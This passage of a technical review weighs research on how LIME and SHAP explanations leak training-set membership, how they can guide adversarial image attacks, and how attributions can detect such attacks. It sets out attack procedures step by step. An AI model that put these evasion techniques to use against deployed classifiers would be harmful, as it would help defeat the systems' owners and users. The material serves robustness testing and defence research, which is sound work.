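| House 2 | 0.724 | 0.584 | 0.113 | 0.126 |
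| House 3 | 0.479 | 0.399 | 0.180 | 0.153 |

A lower rank correlation means that the two sets of explanations order the features less similarly, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as better privacy. They claim that their model beat both the ordinary model and one with differentially private training on every privacy measure, with one exception. But in House 3 the divergence between the two sets of explanations, which should rise, fell from 0.432 with the ordinary model to 0.417 with theirs.

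These results don't show how many members an attacker would identify, because Sharma and colleagues report no accuracy or true positive rate for any of the five statistics they call attacks. Explanations of new hours may resemble those of training hours simply because the household keeps the same habits. Several of the attacks also compare a target's explanation with known training explanations, although the paper assumes an attacker with no access to training data.

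### Adding noise to SHAP values in fraud detection

Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, tested adding noise to Tree SHAP explanations in a federated learning setting, where several banks train a shared model without pooling their records. They simulated three banks with 10,000 card transactions, half of them fraudulent, and deliberately let their decision-tree ensembles overfit.

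Their defence shortens any SHAP vector whose length exceeds 0.8, then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. For comparison, they added noise at the same nominal privacy level to the trees' leaf values. The attacker trained on SHAP vectors from the target itself, labelled as members and non-members, and then judged 1,200 others:

| Model | Attack accuracy | Area under the precision–recall curve | Top ten features kept |
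|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no noise | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% |
| Federated, no noise | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Federated, noise in SHAP values | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% |
| Federated, noise in leaf values | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column and about 0.5 in the second, so noise in the leaf values left the model about as good as guessing. The case for adding noise to the explanations is weaker than it looks, because there was almost no leak for the noise to remove. The attack on the federated model was already indistinguishable from guessing, given a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 1,200 guesses. Gul and Homayounvala did not add noise to the central model's explanations, where there was a clear leak.

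The noise may also have made individual explanations useless. If its scale was the length limit divided by the stated privacy parameter, $0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$, then the noise across 40 features typically has a length of about 6, while the explanation's length is at most 0.8. Keeping eight of the top ten features is plausible only if the rankings are averaged over many transactions, which cancels much of the noise. An auditor might still learn which features matter overall, but a customer asking about one declined payment would get mostly random numbers.

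Noise of this scale also does not give the stated guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1.2$. For Laplace noise, the guarantee depends on the largest possible sum of absolute changes over all features. For two 40-feature vectors of length 0.8, that sum can reach about 10, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 15 for each explanation released.

The results come from a single random seed. In earlier runs with separate length limits for members and non-members, attack accuracy ranged from about 20% to 52%. An attacker with 20% accuracy could reverse every guess and be right 80% of the time, so such a low accuracy does not indicate privacy.

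### Explanations that the caller computes

Switching off the explanation service may not help much, because a caller can compute LIME or Kernel SHAP scores from ordinary predictions, supplying their own background data for Kernel SHAP. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that still benefited from explanations the attacker derived, including one that reconstructed private images from a model that offered no explanations.

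For the same reason, adding noise to LIME scores achieves little if the service still returns exact probabilities for any input. Protecting only the predictions isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues' attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, a defence that distorts the returned probabilities to mislead membership attacks, for the four explanation methods tested, which included LIME and SHAP.

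If a service stops returning explanations, an attacker needs many more requests to compute them from its predictions. At LIME's default of 1,000 masked samples per image, explaining 100,000 candidate images takes 100 million requests, which the service can limit or charge for. The attacker also loses explanations that can't be computed from predictions alone, such as exact gradients, Deep SHAP and Tree SHAP. If the service returns only labels, the attacker's regression becomes much less informative.

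*TIER* (2026) proposes changing how the model responds to altered inputs. During training, it alters a growing percentage of each input, guided by the model's own gradients, and penalises unstable drops in confidence. Liu and colleagues' attack measures those drops, so the protection, if it works, should not depend on who computed the explanation.

### Attackers who know the countermeasure

An informed attacker could apply DeepLeak's larger patches to the shadow model and retrain the attack network on the resulting maps. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not report doing this. Their attack may have failed partly because its network was trained on maps with 50 patches and was then given maps that looked different.

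Sharma and colleagues did not test an informed attacker either. Gul and Homayounvala do not make clear whether they did. They write that they used the same attack procedure for all four models, which would mean training the attacker on noisy explanations, but they list that test as future work.

Noise also protects less if the service draws it afresh for every request, because an attacker can average 100 explanations of the same record and reduce the noise to a tenth. The service can store its first explanation and return it for repeat requests, but an attacker can then submit slightly different copies of the record and average those explanations. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences only against an attacker who doesn't adapt to them.

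Anyone about to release explanations should therefore repeat the attack, giving the attacker a network retrained on protected explanations, repeated queries, and LIME or Kernel SHAP scores computed from the service's own predictions. Differentially private training is the only countermeasure here whose guarantee covers attacks nobody has tried yet. But the DeepLeak comparison used an $\varepsilon$ of 8 to 10, which is too high for the guarantee to mean much, and the training still lowered model accuracy by 2.5% to 10%.

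## Using attributions to generate adversarial images

A robustness test of an image classifier searches for changes that stay within a chosen limit but still flip the label. LIME or SHAP might shorten that search by showing which parts of the image support the correct label. Attacks that use the scores mostly follow the same procedure:

1. The tester sets a limit on the change, such as the most that any pixel value may move, and a maximum number of queries.
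2. The tester computes LIME or SHAP scores for the correct class.
3. The tester changes only the high-scoring pixels or patches, or changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its score.
4. The tester queries the model with the altered image and stops if the label has flipped.
5. Otherwise the tester alters more pixels, or computes new scores, and tries again until the queries run out.

An attacker can use the scores to change fewer pixels or to make fewer queries. Changing fewer pixels matters if the attacker can only cover part of an object, for example with a sticker. Making fewer queries matters to an outsider who pays for each one. An attack can change few pixels and still need many queries. For example, restoring the altered pixels one at a time, and checking the label after each, leaves fewer of them altered but takes one query per pixel.

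The same procedure could rank the words to replace in a text. However, in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*, Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) used LIME only to explain classifiers before and after text attacks, not to guide the attacks.

### Why a high score can mark the wrong place

LIME and SHAP measure how a model's output changes when a component of the image is removed, and removal usually changes the pixel values by a large amount. An attacker under an $L_\infty$ limit can change each pixel value only slightly, so the attack depends on how steeply the output changes around the image's current values.

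Take an invented model with two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 3\min(1,\, 2x_1) + \max(0,\, 10x_2 - 9).$$

The model predicts the correct label when $s$ is above 3.5. Both pixels are currently 1, so $s = 4$. A missing pixel counts as 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 3 | 1 |
| Effect of darkening the pixel by 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 0.58 | 0.05 |

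LIME would give the same scores, because the function is a sum of separate terms. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, an attacker who trusts the scores would darken pixel 1 and fail, although darkening pixel 2 by 0.05 would have worked.

The ranking becomes useful if the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Suppose the model keeps its label until $s$ falls to 2.5. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.75 then changes the label, but no change to pixel 2 can. Attributions should therefore help more with attacks that change a few pixels a lot than with attacks that change every pixel a little.

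Linear SHAP has the same limitation. It gives a pixel at its average value a score of zero, however large the pixel's weight, but a small change to that pixel still shifts the output by the weight times the change.

The attacker also can't use a LIME score, unlike the gradient, to determine whether to brighten or darken the pixels inside a patch.

### Correcting another attack with SHAP

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *EG-Booster*, used SHAP to improve adversarial images that an existing attack had already produced. Their software works in four steps:

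1. An existing attack alters the image, successfully or not.
2. SHAP scores each pixel value of the original image for the correct class.
3. The software restores the original value of each pixel with a negative score. If the altered image had fooled the model and restoring the pixel brings back the correct label, the software reinstates the change.
4. If the model still gives the correct label, the software adds random changes to pixels with positive scores, one at a time. It shrinks any change that would break the limit, and stops when the label flips.

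Amich and Eshete used Deep Explainer, the SHAP package's tool for neural networks. They write that SHAP has no access to the target model, and that their method therefore also suits black-box tests. That would be true of Kernel SHAP but not of Deep Explainer, so a black-box tester would need another explainer or a substitute model.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They tried limits from 0.1 to 0.7, with MNIST's pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and report that guidance raised success rates across that range. The table shows some of the results at a limit of 0.3. Projected gradient descent takes repeated small steps along the gradient, while HopSkipJump and SPSA use only the model's outputs.

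| Target model | Attack and limit | Success without SHAP | Success with SHAP | Change in number of altered pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Fast gradient sign, $L_\infty$ | 28.2% | 89.7% | +14% |
| MNIST, small network | Projected gradient descent, $L_\infty$ | 55.1% | 88.7% | −4% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Projected gradient descent, $L_\infty$ | 91.1% | 92.3% | −51% |
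| CIFAR-10, small network | HopSkipJump, $L_\infty$ | 14.0% | 28.9% | −36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images | Projected gradient descent, $L_2$ | 9.7% | 18.4% | −41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images | SPSA, $L_\infty$ | 10.8% | 23.5% | −42% |

The large gains on MNIST may be due more to weak original attacks than to SHAP. If the straight-line distance between two images is at most 0.3, no single pixel can differ by more than 0.3. Every change that the $L_2$ limit permits is therefore also possible under the $L_\infty$ limit, so a good $L_\infty$ attack should succeed at least as often as an $L_2$ attack. But one unguided gradient attack on the MNIST model succeeded on 99.8% of images under the $L_2$ limit, while the unguided $L_\infty$ attacks succeeded on only 28% to 55%. Either the $L_2$ attack exceeded its limit or the $L_\infty$ attacks stopped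 well short of what theirs allowed. If they stopped short, some other way of continuing the search might have helped as much as SHAP did.

Another problem with the HopSkipJump result is that Amich and Eshete calculate success over the whole test set, and the small CIFAR-10 network already misclassified 13.6% of the unaltered images. If the 14.0% includes those images, the original attack added only 0.4 percentage points.

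The reduction in altered pixels is the more convincing result. On CIFAR-10, the method removed between a third and a half of the changes without lowering the success rate. However, step 3 keeps only the changes needed to fool the model, so it would remove unnecessary ones in any order. Measuring SHAP's contribution would require running steps 3 and 4 with randomly assigned signs, and Amich and Eshete report no such control.

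They don't count queries either. Steps 3 and 4 can check the label once per pixel value, so they can add up to 784 checks for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image to the queries needed for the original attack and the explanation. The method took an average of 0.55 seconds per MNIST image and 82 seconds per image on the ResNet-50, using a Tesla K80 graphics card.

Using only the signs of the scores makes the method stable. SHAP's ten highest-ranked features varied between runs, but the model's predictions for the resulting adversarial images were almost identical across ten runs.

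Guidance can work better when features are binary. In Amich and Eshete's *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), attacks guided by LIME and SHAP left the target models' accuracy 13.4% lower, on average, than unguided attacks did. On CuckooTrace, a dataset with binary features, the guided attack defeated almost every model completely. An attacker can change a binary feature only by flipping it, which is also the kind of change that the explanation measures.

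### Scaling the change by SHAP values

A more recent attack uses the size of the SHAP values as well. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) noticed that pixels near the middle of the brightness range had SHAP values close to zero, while very bright and very dark pixels could have large ones. The brightness at which SHAP values were close to zero was around 0.4 for photographs of animal faces and at or below 0.3 for MNIST digits, which are mostly black.

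Linear SHAP gives a score of zero to pixels at their average value, which could explain this pattern. If so, the neutral point should be near the average brightness, and lower for dark images. The pattern may therefore reflect the reference that SHAP uses rather than any weakness in the classifier.

The attack selects pixels whose SHAP value $\phi$ is at least $v$ in size, and moves them by

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \begin{cases} -|\phi| & \text{if } x \ge 1-h,\\ +|\phi| & \text{if } x \le h. \end{cases}$$

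Mollard and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to twice the standard deviation of the SHAP values, $\varepsilon$ to $1/20$ divided by that standard deviation, and $h$ to between 0.2 and 0.3. With these settings, every selected pixel moves by at least 0.1, and a pixel with a score of six standard deviations moves by 0.3. The formula doesn't limit how far a single pixel can move.

The formula also doesn't do what Mollard and colleagues propose. They argue that weakening the evidence for the correct class is not enough, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and that an attacker should also strengthen the evidence against the class by pushing pixels with negative scores towards black or white. But the formula doesn't depend on the sign of $\phi$, so it moves pixels with positive and negative scores alike towards the midpoint between black and white. Their argument also conflicts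 with EG-Booster, which restores pixels with negative scores on the assumption that changing them is pointless.

They compared the attack with a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several small steps:

| Dataset | Target model | Gradient attack: size | Gradient attack: success | SHAP attack: $\varepsilon$ | SHAP attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | Network with 76,000 parameters | 0.2 | 52% | 50 | 73% |
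| Cats and dogs | EfficientNetB7, 66 million parameters | 0.01 | 98% | 80 | 89% |
| MNIST | Network with 450,000 parameters | 0.2 | 34% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Human faces | Network with 76,000 parameters | 0.2 | 69% | 60 | 98% |

The SHAP attack did better on three of the four datasets, but Mollard and colleagues matched the sizes of the two attacks by eye. The two values of $\varepsilon$ can't be compared, because one multiplies a SHAP value and the other is a change in brightness, and the paper gives no common measure of distance. The SHAP attack may have done better only because it was allowed larger changes. Mollard and colleagues say that their attack needs to alter fewer pixels, but they don't report how many it altered.

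The paper attributes the gradient attack's failures to uninformative gradients. When a model is very confident, its loss is almost flat, and the sign of a tiny gradient can point the wrong way. In some of the paper's tests, the gradient attack even raised the model's confidence in the correct class. SHAP compares outputs across much larger changes, so a flat region around the image matters less. This is a plausible advantage, but any search that uses only the model's outputs also avoids the gradient. Comparing the SHAP attack with such a search would show whether SHAP itself is useful here.

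Mollard and colleagues report no query counts. They treat the attack as white-box and warn that computing SHAP values for large images or many classes can require a lot of computing power.

### Using explanations to save queries

*On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) counts the queries used in attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks used 100 images that the model had classified correctly. In this setting, the service returns an explanation with every prediction.

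An attacker without an explanation can estimate the gradient by moving the image a short distance $\delta$ along random directions $u_b$, forwards and backwards:

$$\tilde\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{2\delta B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big[f(x+\delta u_b) - f(x-\delta u_b)\big]\,u_b.$$

Each estimate takes $2B$ queries. If a direction raises the probability of the correct class, the attacker moves the opposite way. Random directions are inefficient because an image has so many pixels, so Quan and colleagues mixed the explanation $e$ into each one:

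$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e,$$

where $u$ is random and $\lambda$ was 0.9. The table gives the share of images that the attack changed to any wrong label, with an $L_2$ limit of 1.25:

| Explanation | After 1,000 queries | After 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% |

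With the gradient as the explanation, the attack needed less than a tenth of the queries, unsurprisingly, since the service returned what the attacker was trying to estimate. The other two explanations helped early on, but then the attack stopped improving. Quan and colleagues show that mixing in an explanation adds an error proportional to $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. The error is zero if the two point the same way and 99% of its maximum at a cosine of 0.1. Further queries don't remove it.

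LIME can't supply a good direction because it gives every pixel in a patch the same score. Quan and colleagues therefore used only the size of LIME's scores, making the random changes larger in high-scoring patches. They describe the improvement as limited. With gradients, the same technique cut the number of queries by a factor of three to five. They did not test SHAP.

Even the limited gain with LIME depends on the service computing the explanation. An attacker who has to compute it needs 1,000 more queries at LIME's default settings.

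### Searching superpixels without an explanation

An attack can also use superpixels without scoring them first. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, use this search:

1. Raise every value in the image by the full limit, 4/255.
2. Choose a region at random and reverse the change inside it, so that raised values become lowered ones and the other way round.
3. Query the model. Keep the reversal unless it makes the attack's objective worse. The objective is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class.
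4. After trying every region, divide the image into smaller ones and continue.

The first region is the whole image. The software then divides the image into up to 4 superpixels, then up to 16, 64 and 256, and treats the three colour channels separately. If each division produces the full number of superpixels, trying every region takes 61 queries by the end of the 16-superpixel stage and 1,021 by the end of the 256-superpixel stage.

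Oe and colleagues tested the attack on 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist adversarial images, using 5,000 images. They compared it with four earlier black-box attacks that change rectangular regions. On average it beat the best of the four by 1.65 percentage points after 100 queries and by 2.10 points after 1,000. Three of the models show the range:

| Target model | Best earlier attack, 100 queries | Superpixel Attack, 100 queries | Best earlier attack, 1,000 queries | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries |
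|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 50.1% | 47.5% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 42.0% | 44.4% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| XCiT-L12, robust | 30.7% | 32.3% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

These percentages include images that the model already misclassified before the attack, so they overstate what the attack achieved. The differences between attacks are still meaningful because all of them were tested on the same images and models. These differences are small but consistent, and an earlier attack did best only on the standard ResNet-50 after 100 queries.

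Superpixels account for only part of the improvement, because Oe and colleagues also introduced a new search method. In a test on one model, they kept the search method fixed, varied the shape of the regions, and found that compact regions of nearly uniform colour worked best. An attack guided by LIME also changes superpixels, so it could benefit from their shape even if LIME's scores were useless.

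### Comparing guided and unguided attacks at equal cost

An explanation saves queries only if it shortens the search by more than it costs. If the unguided search needs $Q$ queries, the explanation takes $E$, and guidance makes the search $k$ times as fast, the guided attack is cheaper when

$$E + \frac{Q}{k} < Q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q > \frac{k}{k-1}\,E.$$

With LIME's default settings, $E = 1{,}000$, so the unguided search must be long for guidance to pay off:

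| Guided search is faster by a factor of | Unguided search must need more than |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5,000 queries |
| 2 | 2,000 queries |
| 10 | 1,111 queries |

For the same number of masks, Kernel SHAP requires 100 times as many model queries with 100 background images as with one, far more than most of these attacks use in total. Recomputing the scores after each round of changes multiplies the number of queries again.

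The queries used to compute the explanation also can't produce a successful attack, because removing half of an image's patches changes it by far more than the size limit allows. Superpixel Attack only queries images within the limit, and any of them may flip the label.

On the standard ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack's success rate rose from 47.5% after 100 queries to 87.3% after 1,000. If an attacker with 1,000 queries used 900 of them to compute an explanation, the explanation would have to raise the success rate of the remaining 100-query search by about 40 percentage points to match 1,000 queries of unguided search. On the robust ResNet-50, the required gain is about 6 points.

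None of these studies tests a LIME-guided or SHAP-guided attack against an unguided superpixel search with the same total number of queries. Their published success rates can't be compared directly either, because their perturbation limits differ. Quan and colleagues used an $L_2$ limit of 1.25, while the limit of 4/255 in Superpixel Attack allows an $L_2$ distance of up to about 6.1 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, almost five times as much. There is therefore little evidence that LIME or SHAP makes image attacks more efficient, and the only direct test of LIME found little benefit.

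A fair test would give three attacks the same images, size limit and 1,000 queries:

- Superpixel Attack spends all 1,000 queries on its search.
- A guided version spends 200 on a small LIME explanation and 800 on the search, starting with the highest-ranked patches.
- A control also spends 200 on the explanation, but shuffles the scores between patches before it starts the search.

The gap between the second and third attacks would measure how much the ranking helps, much as the comparison with randomly chosen pixels did in the membership experiments. The gap between the first and second would show whether the ranking was worth computing.

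A tester who owns the model has less reason to limit queries and can compute exact gradients. That tester should first run a well-tuned gradient attack and an output-only search such as Superpixel Attack, then add an attribution-guided attack to look for failures the first two missed. The guided attack may fail to flip the label even when the model is easy to fool through pixels that LIME or SHAP ranked low.

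## Detecting adversarial inputs from their attributions

Defenders can also use attributions to detect adversarial inputs. If a classifier labels an altered photograph of a car "cat", the attribution scores for "cat" may differ from those for photographs of real cats. Researchers published two influential detectors based on this idea in 2019 and tested them on very small images.

### A detector trained on SHAP values

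*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) starts from the idea that a classifier uses both robust and non-robust features. Robust features, such as a car's wheels and windows, survive slight changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class well, and small changes can create or destroy them. An attack limited to small changes has to work mainly through non-robust features, so the classifier's decision on an adversarial image should depend on them more than usual.

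Fidel and colleagues look for this difference in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, because its neurons represent high-level features. Their method has four steps:

1. The defender collects normal images and attacks others, each time choosing at random an attack method, a distance measure, the settings and a wrong target class. Attacked images stay in the collection only if the classifier assigns them to the target class.
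2. SHAP's Deep Explainer computes a SHAP value for every neuron in the penultimate layer and every class. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image gets 640 values, which together form its signature.
3. The defender trains a second neural network to tell normal signatures from adversarial ones.
4. For each new input, the software computes the signature and passes it to the second network, which returns a score for how likely the input is to be adversarial.

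In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. Signatures of ordinary cars had five distinctive rows, each containing one neuron's SHAP values. After the attack, two of these rows remained and part of a pattern typical of cats appeared. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the remaining rows represent robust features of cars, but they call this speculation.

The attacks in the main test included the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. To simulate an unknown attack, Fidel and colleagues removed one combination of attack method and distance measure from the training data and tested the detector on it. They repeated this for every combination:

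| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 93.39% | 99.25% |
| Values in a signature | 640 | 1,280 |
| Training images, normal and adversarial | 19,463 and 10,134 | 27,239 and 26,500 |
| Test images, normal and adversarial | 9,339 and 7,995 | 9,910 and 9,679 |
| AUC, same attacks in training and test | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, tested attack absent from training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

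Leaving an attack out of the training data made almost no difference to the detector's results. But removing PGD with one distance measure can leave PGD with another in the data, so the detector may still have trained on a very similar attack to the "unknown" one.

The test also seems to have left out the 661 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier misclassifies without any attack, because it used 9,339 normal images, exactly the number that a classifier with 93.39% accuracy gets right out of 10,000. The misclassified images may also have unusual signatures. If the detector flagged all 661 of them and 5% of the correctly classified images, its false-positive rate would be about 11%.

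### Whether SHAP adds anything to the activations

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, only one layer of weights separates the 64 activations of the penultimate layer from the class scores. If Deep Explainer explains those scores before the software converts them into probabilities, the model is linear and Linear SHAP's formula applies:

$$\phi_{j,c} = w_{j,c}\,(a_j - E[a_j]).$$

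Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{j,c}$ is its weight for class $c$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for this image and 1 on average, and its weights are 0.5 for "cat" and −0.25 for "car". Its SHAP values are then 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for "car". For every image, the neuron's SHAP values are these same weights multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average. The 640 values in the signature therefore contain only the information in the 64 activations.

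If Deep Explainer explains the probabilities instead, the formula is more complicated, but the signature still depends only on the activations and fixed background data. SHAP might arrange this information in a way that makes the detector easier to train. Testing this would require training the same detector on the 64 activations alone, a comparison Fidel and colleagues do not report.

An earlier detector that used activations directly had a reported average accuracy of 87% when trained and tested on data from the same attack. That figure can't serve as a baseline because it comes from different experiments and measures accuracy instead of AUC.

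### The spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use a simpler attribution. Leave-one-out replaces one input value at a time with a reference value, such as 0, and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ replaced. Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores vary more widely for adversarial images than for normal ones. They measure this variation by the interquartile range,

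$$\text{IQR}(\phi) = Q_{0.75}(\phi) - Q_{0.25}(\phi),$$

which is the range that contains the middle half of the scores. The simplest version of the detector flags an image if its IQR exceeds a threshold.

Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where the attribution scores spread more widely because the classifier's confidence is low, as in the variance test for membership. Suppose the middle half of the replacements change the log odds by between −0.05 and +0.05. The scores then have an interquartile range of about 0.001 for an image with a predicted probability of 0.99, and 0.024 for one with a predicted probability of 0.60. A threshold on the classifier's confidence would therefore separate these two images just as well, without computing an attribution.

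An attack can also continue past the boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that the IQR test then works poorly. They therefore extended the detector to the network's inner layers, computing leave-one-out scores for individual neurons:

$$\phi_{n,i}(x) = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}),$$

where $f_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$. Running the network once on each altered image gives the activations of all layers, so this requires no further queries. A logistic regression then combines the spreads for different neurons into one score. Yang and colleagues call this multi-layer version ML-LOO.

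For each attack, they trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and the corresponding originals, and tested it on another 1,000 of each. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The TPR columns are for a false-positive rate of 1%, and the last column is for a detector trained only on C&W images:

| Attack | AUC, ML-LOO | TPR, ML-LOO | TPR, best of three other detectors | TPR, ML-LOO trained only on C&W |
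|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.995 | 86% | 57% | – |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 54% | 21% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 82% | 29% | 4% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 60% | 72% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.997 | 92% | 64% | 82% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 49% | 45% |

DeepFool takes repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary, Boundary Attack uses only the predicted labels, and JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible. ML-LOO clearly beat the other detectors on all attacks except JSMA.

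The last column is a harder test of unknown attacks than the one Fidel and colleagues ran, because the detector had trained on only one attack. It still detected DeepFool and Boundary Attack, which, like C&W, look for small changes measured by $L_2$, but it caught only 4% of the fast gradient sign images. The fall for PGD is harder to interpret because the two figures seem to come from different sets of images. The 21% appears to come from PGD images with mixed size limits, and a detector trained on such images caught 60% of that same set.

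A detector with a high AUC can still miss most adversarial inputs at a low false-positive rate. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 on C&W images but detected only 7% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Yang and colleagues also trained ML-LOO on C&W images with mixed levels of confidence in the wrong class, and then tested it on different levels:

| Confidence of the tested images | AUC, ML-LOO | AUC, best other detector | TPR at 1% FPR, ML-LOO |
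|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.711 | 0.641 | 12% |
| Mixed | 0.840 | 0.649 | 25% |
| High | 0.988 | 0.966 | 87% |

The detector had an AUC of 0.995 in the main experiment, but it was trained and tested on similar C&W images, so it may have partly learned the confidence typical of that attack. Comparing it with a detector that used only the predicted probability would show how much the leave-one-out scores added, but the three detectors in the comparison all use hidden layers. One measures the density of nearby examples and the network's uncertainty, another measures how the distances to neighbouring examples grow, and the third measures the distance to the typical activations of each class.

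ML-LOO removes parts of the input, as LIME and SHAP do, but it uses neither method. Yang and colleagues write that leave-one-out worked best of the attribution methods they tried, which included integrated gradients, so a more elaborate attribution method doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

### Finding the attacked region with LIME

An investigator who already suspects an attack may want to know where the attacker altered the image. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) tests whether explanations can help locate the alterations. The researchers used crops from 112 photographs they had taken themselves, to ensure that the classifier, Inception v3, had not trained on them.

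Göpfert and colleagues divided each photograph into regions and, for up to ten of the largest, tried to make the classifier predict "wolf spider" by altering that region alone. This produced 608 successful adversarial examples in which the altered region was known. They then used LIME to explain each "wolf spider" prediction and selected the top patch, the top two patches and so on up to the top 20. They compared each selection with the altered region using the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap as in the malaria experiment. For example, if the region has 1,000 pixels, the selection has 1,500 and they share 800, the index is 800/1,700, or 0.47.

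They did the same for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. For both, they selected as many pixels as LIME's patches contained. For each of the 12,160 selections (608 images × 20 sizes), they ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
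| Plain gradient | 2.58 |

LIME suits this task because covering the altered region also removes the attack, which should lower the probability of "wolf spider". Covering regions is therefore more useful for detection than for an attacker who uses LIME to choose which pixels to change slightly.

But the comparison favoured LIME, because the altered regions were connected areas and LIME selects whole patches, whereas the gradient methods could select scattered pixels. Ranking LIME's patches by their average gradient would remove this advantage. The average ranks also don't show how much of each region LIME found. Göpfert and colleagues report that all three methods did clearly better than random pixels, but randomly chosen patches would have been a stricter baseline for LIME.

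The experiment also didn't test detection, because every image contained an attack. LIME highlights some patches of a normal photograph too. Göpfert and colleagues left comparing the explanations of adversarial and normal images to future work.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests whether attributions for text classifiers identify the words that an attacker inserted or substituted, but only on texts where the attack worked.

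### Attacks on text

An attacker can change a text classifier's output by replacing a few words with others of similar meaning. In an example that Devabhakthini and colleagues reproduce, replacing "offers" with "prescribes" and "rare" with "sparse" changed a film review's classification from positive to negative, with the classifier's confidence at 100% both times. A replacement word that changes the output this much should get a large attribution score, even though "sparse" would hardly affect a human reader's judgement.

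In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) adapted a detection method from computer vision to text, training a detector on SHAP values. They report that it beat the best earlier methods on two benchmarks, needed few training examples and, in some cases, worked on other datasets without retraining. Such transfer is useful because the defender may not have adversarial examples from the setting where the classifier will be used. However, it doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind of attack.

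A detector can also measure the influence of words without SHAP. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) measures how the classifier's raw class scores vary with individual words, and trains a separate model on the results. It argues that this works because the words an attacker substitutes have an unusually strong effect on the output, and notes that changing two or three words is enough to alter the label of most sentences. Removing each word of a 20-word sentence in turn takes 21 queries, including one for the original sentence. SHAP may need many more, so this method is a natural baseline for it.

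*TextShield* (2023) combines a detector with a corrector. The detector flags adversarial sentences using saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, and the corrector then tries to restore a harmless version of the text. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods. For text, too, SHAP is only one of several ways to measure which words matter.

### Network traffic and radio signals

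A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) train their detector without adversarial examples. It protects a classifier that labels network traffic from connected household and industrial devices as benign or malicious. An attacker tries to make malicious traffic look benign.

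The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Sharma, Xue and colleagues train it on SHAP values for unaltered traffic, so it should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. It flags traffic as adversarial if the reconstruction error

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x)\|^2$$

exceeds a threshold, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of SHAP values and $\hat\phi(x)$ is its reconstruction. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.01:

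| | SHAP values | Reconstruction | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
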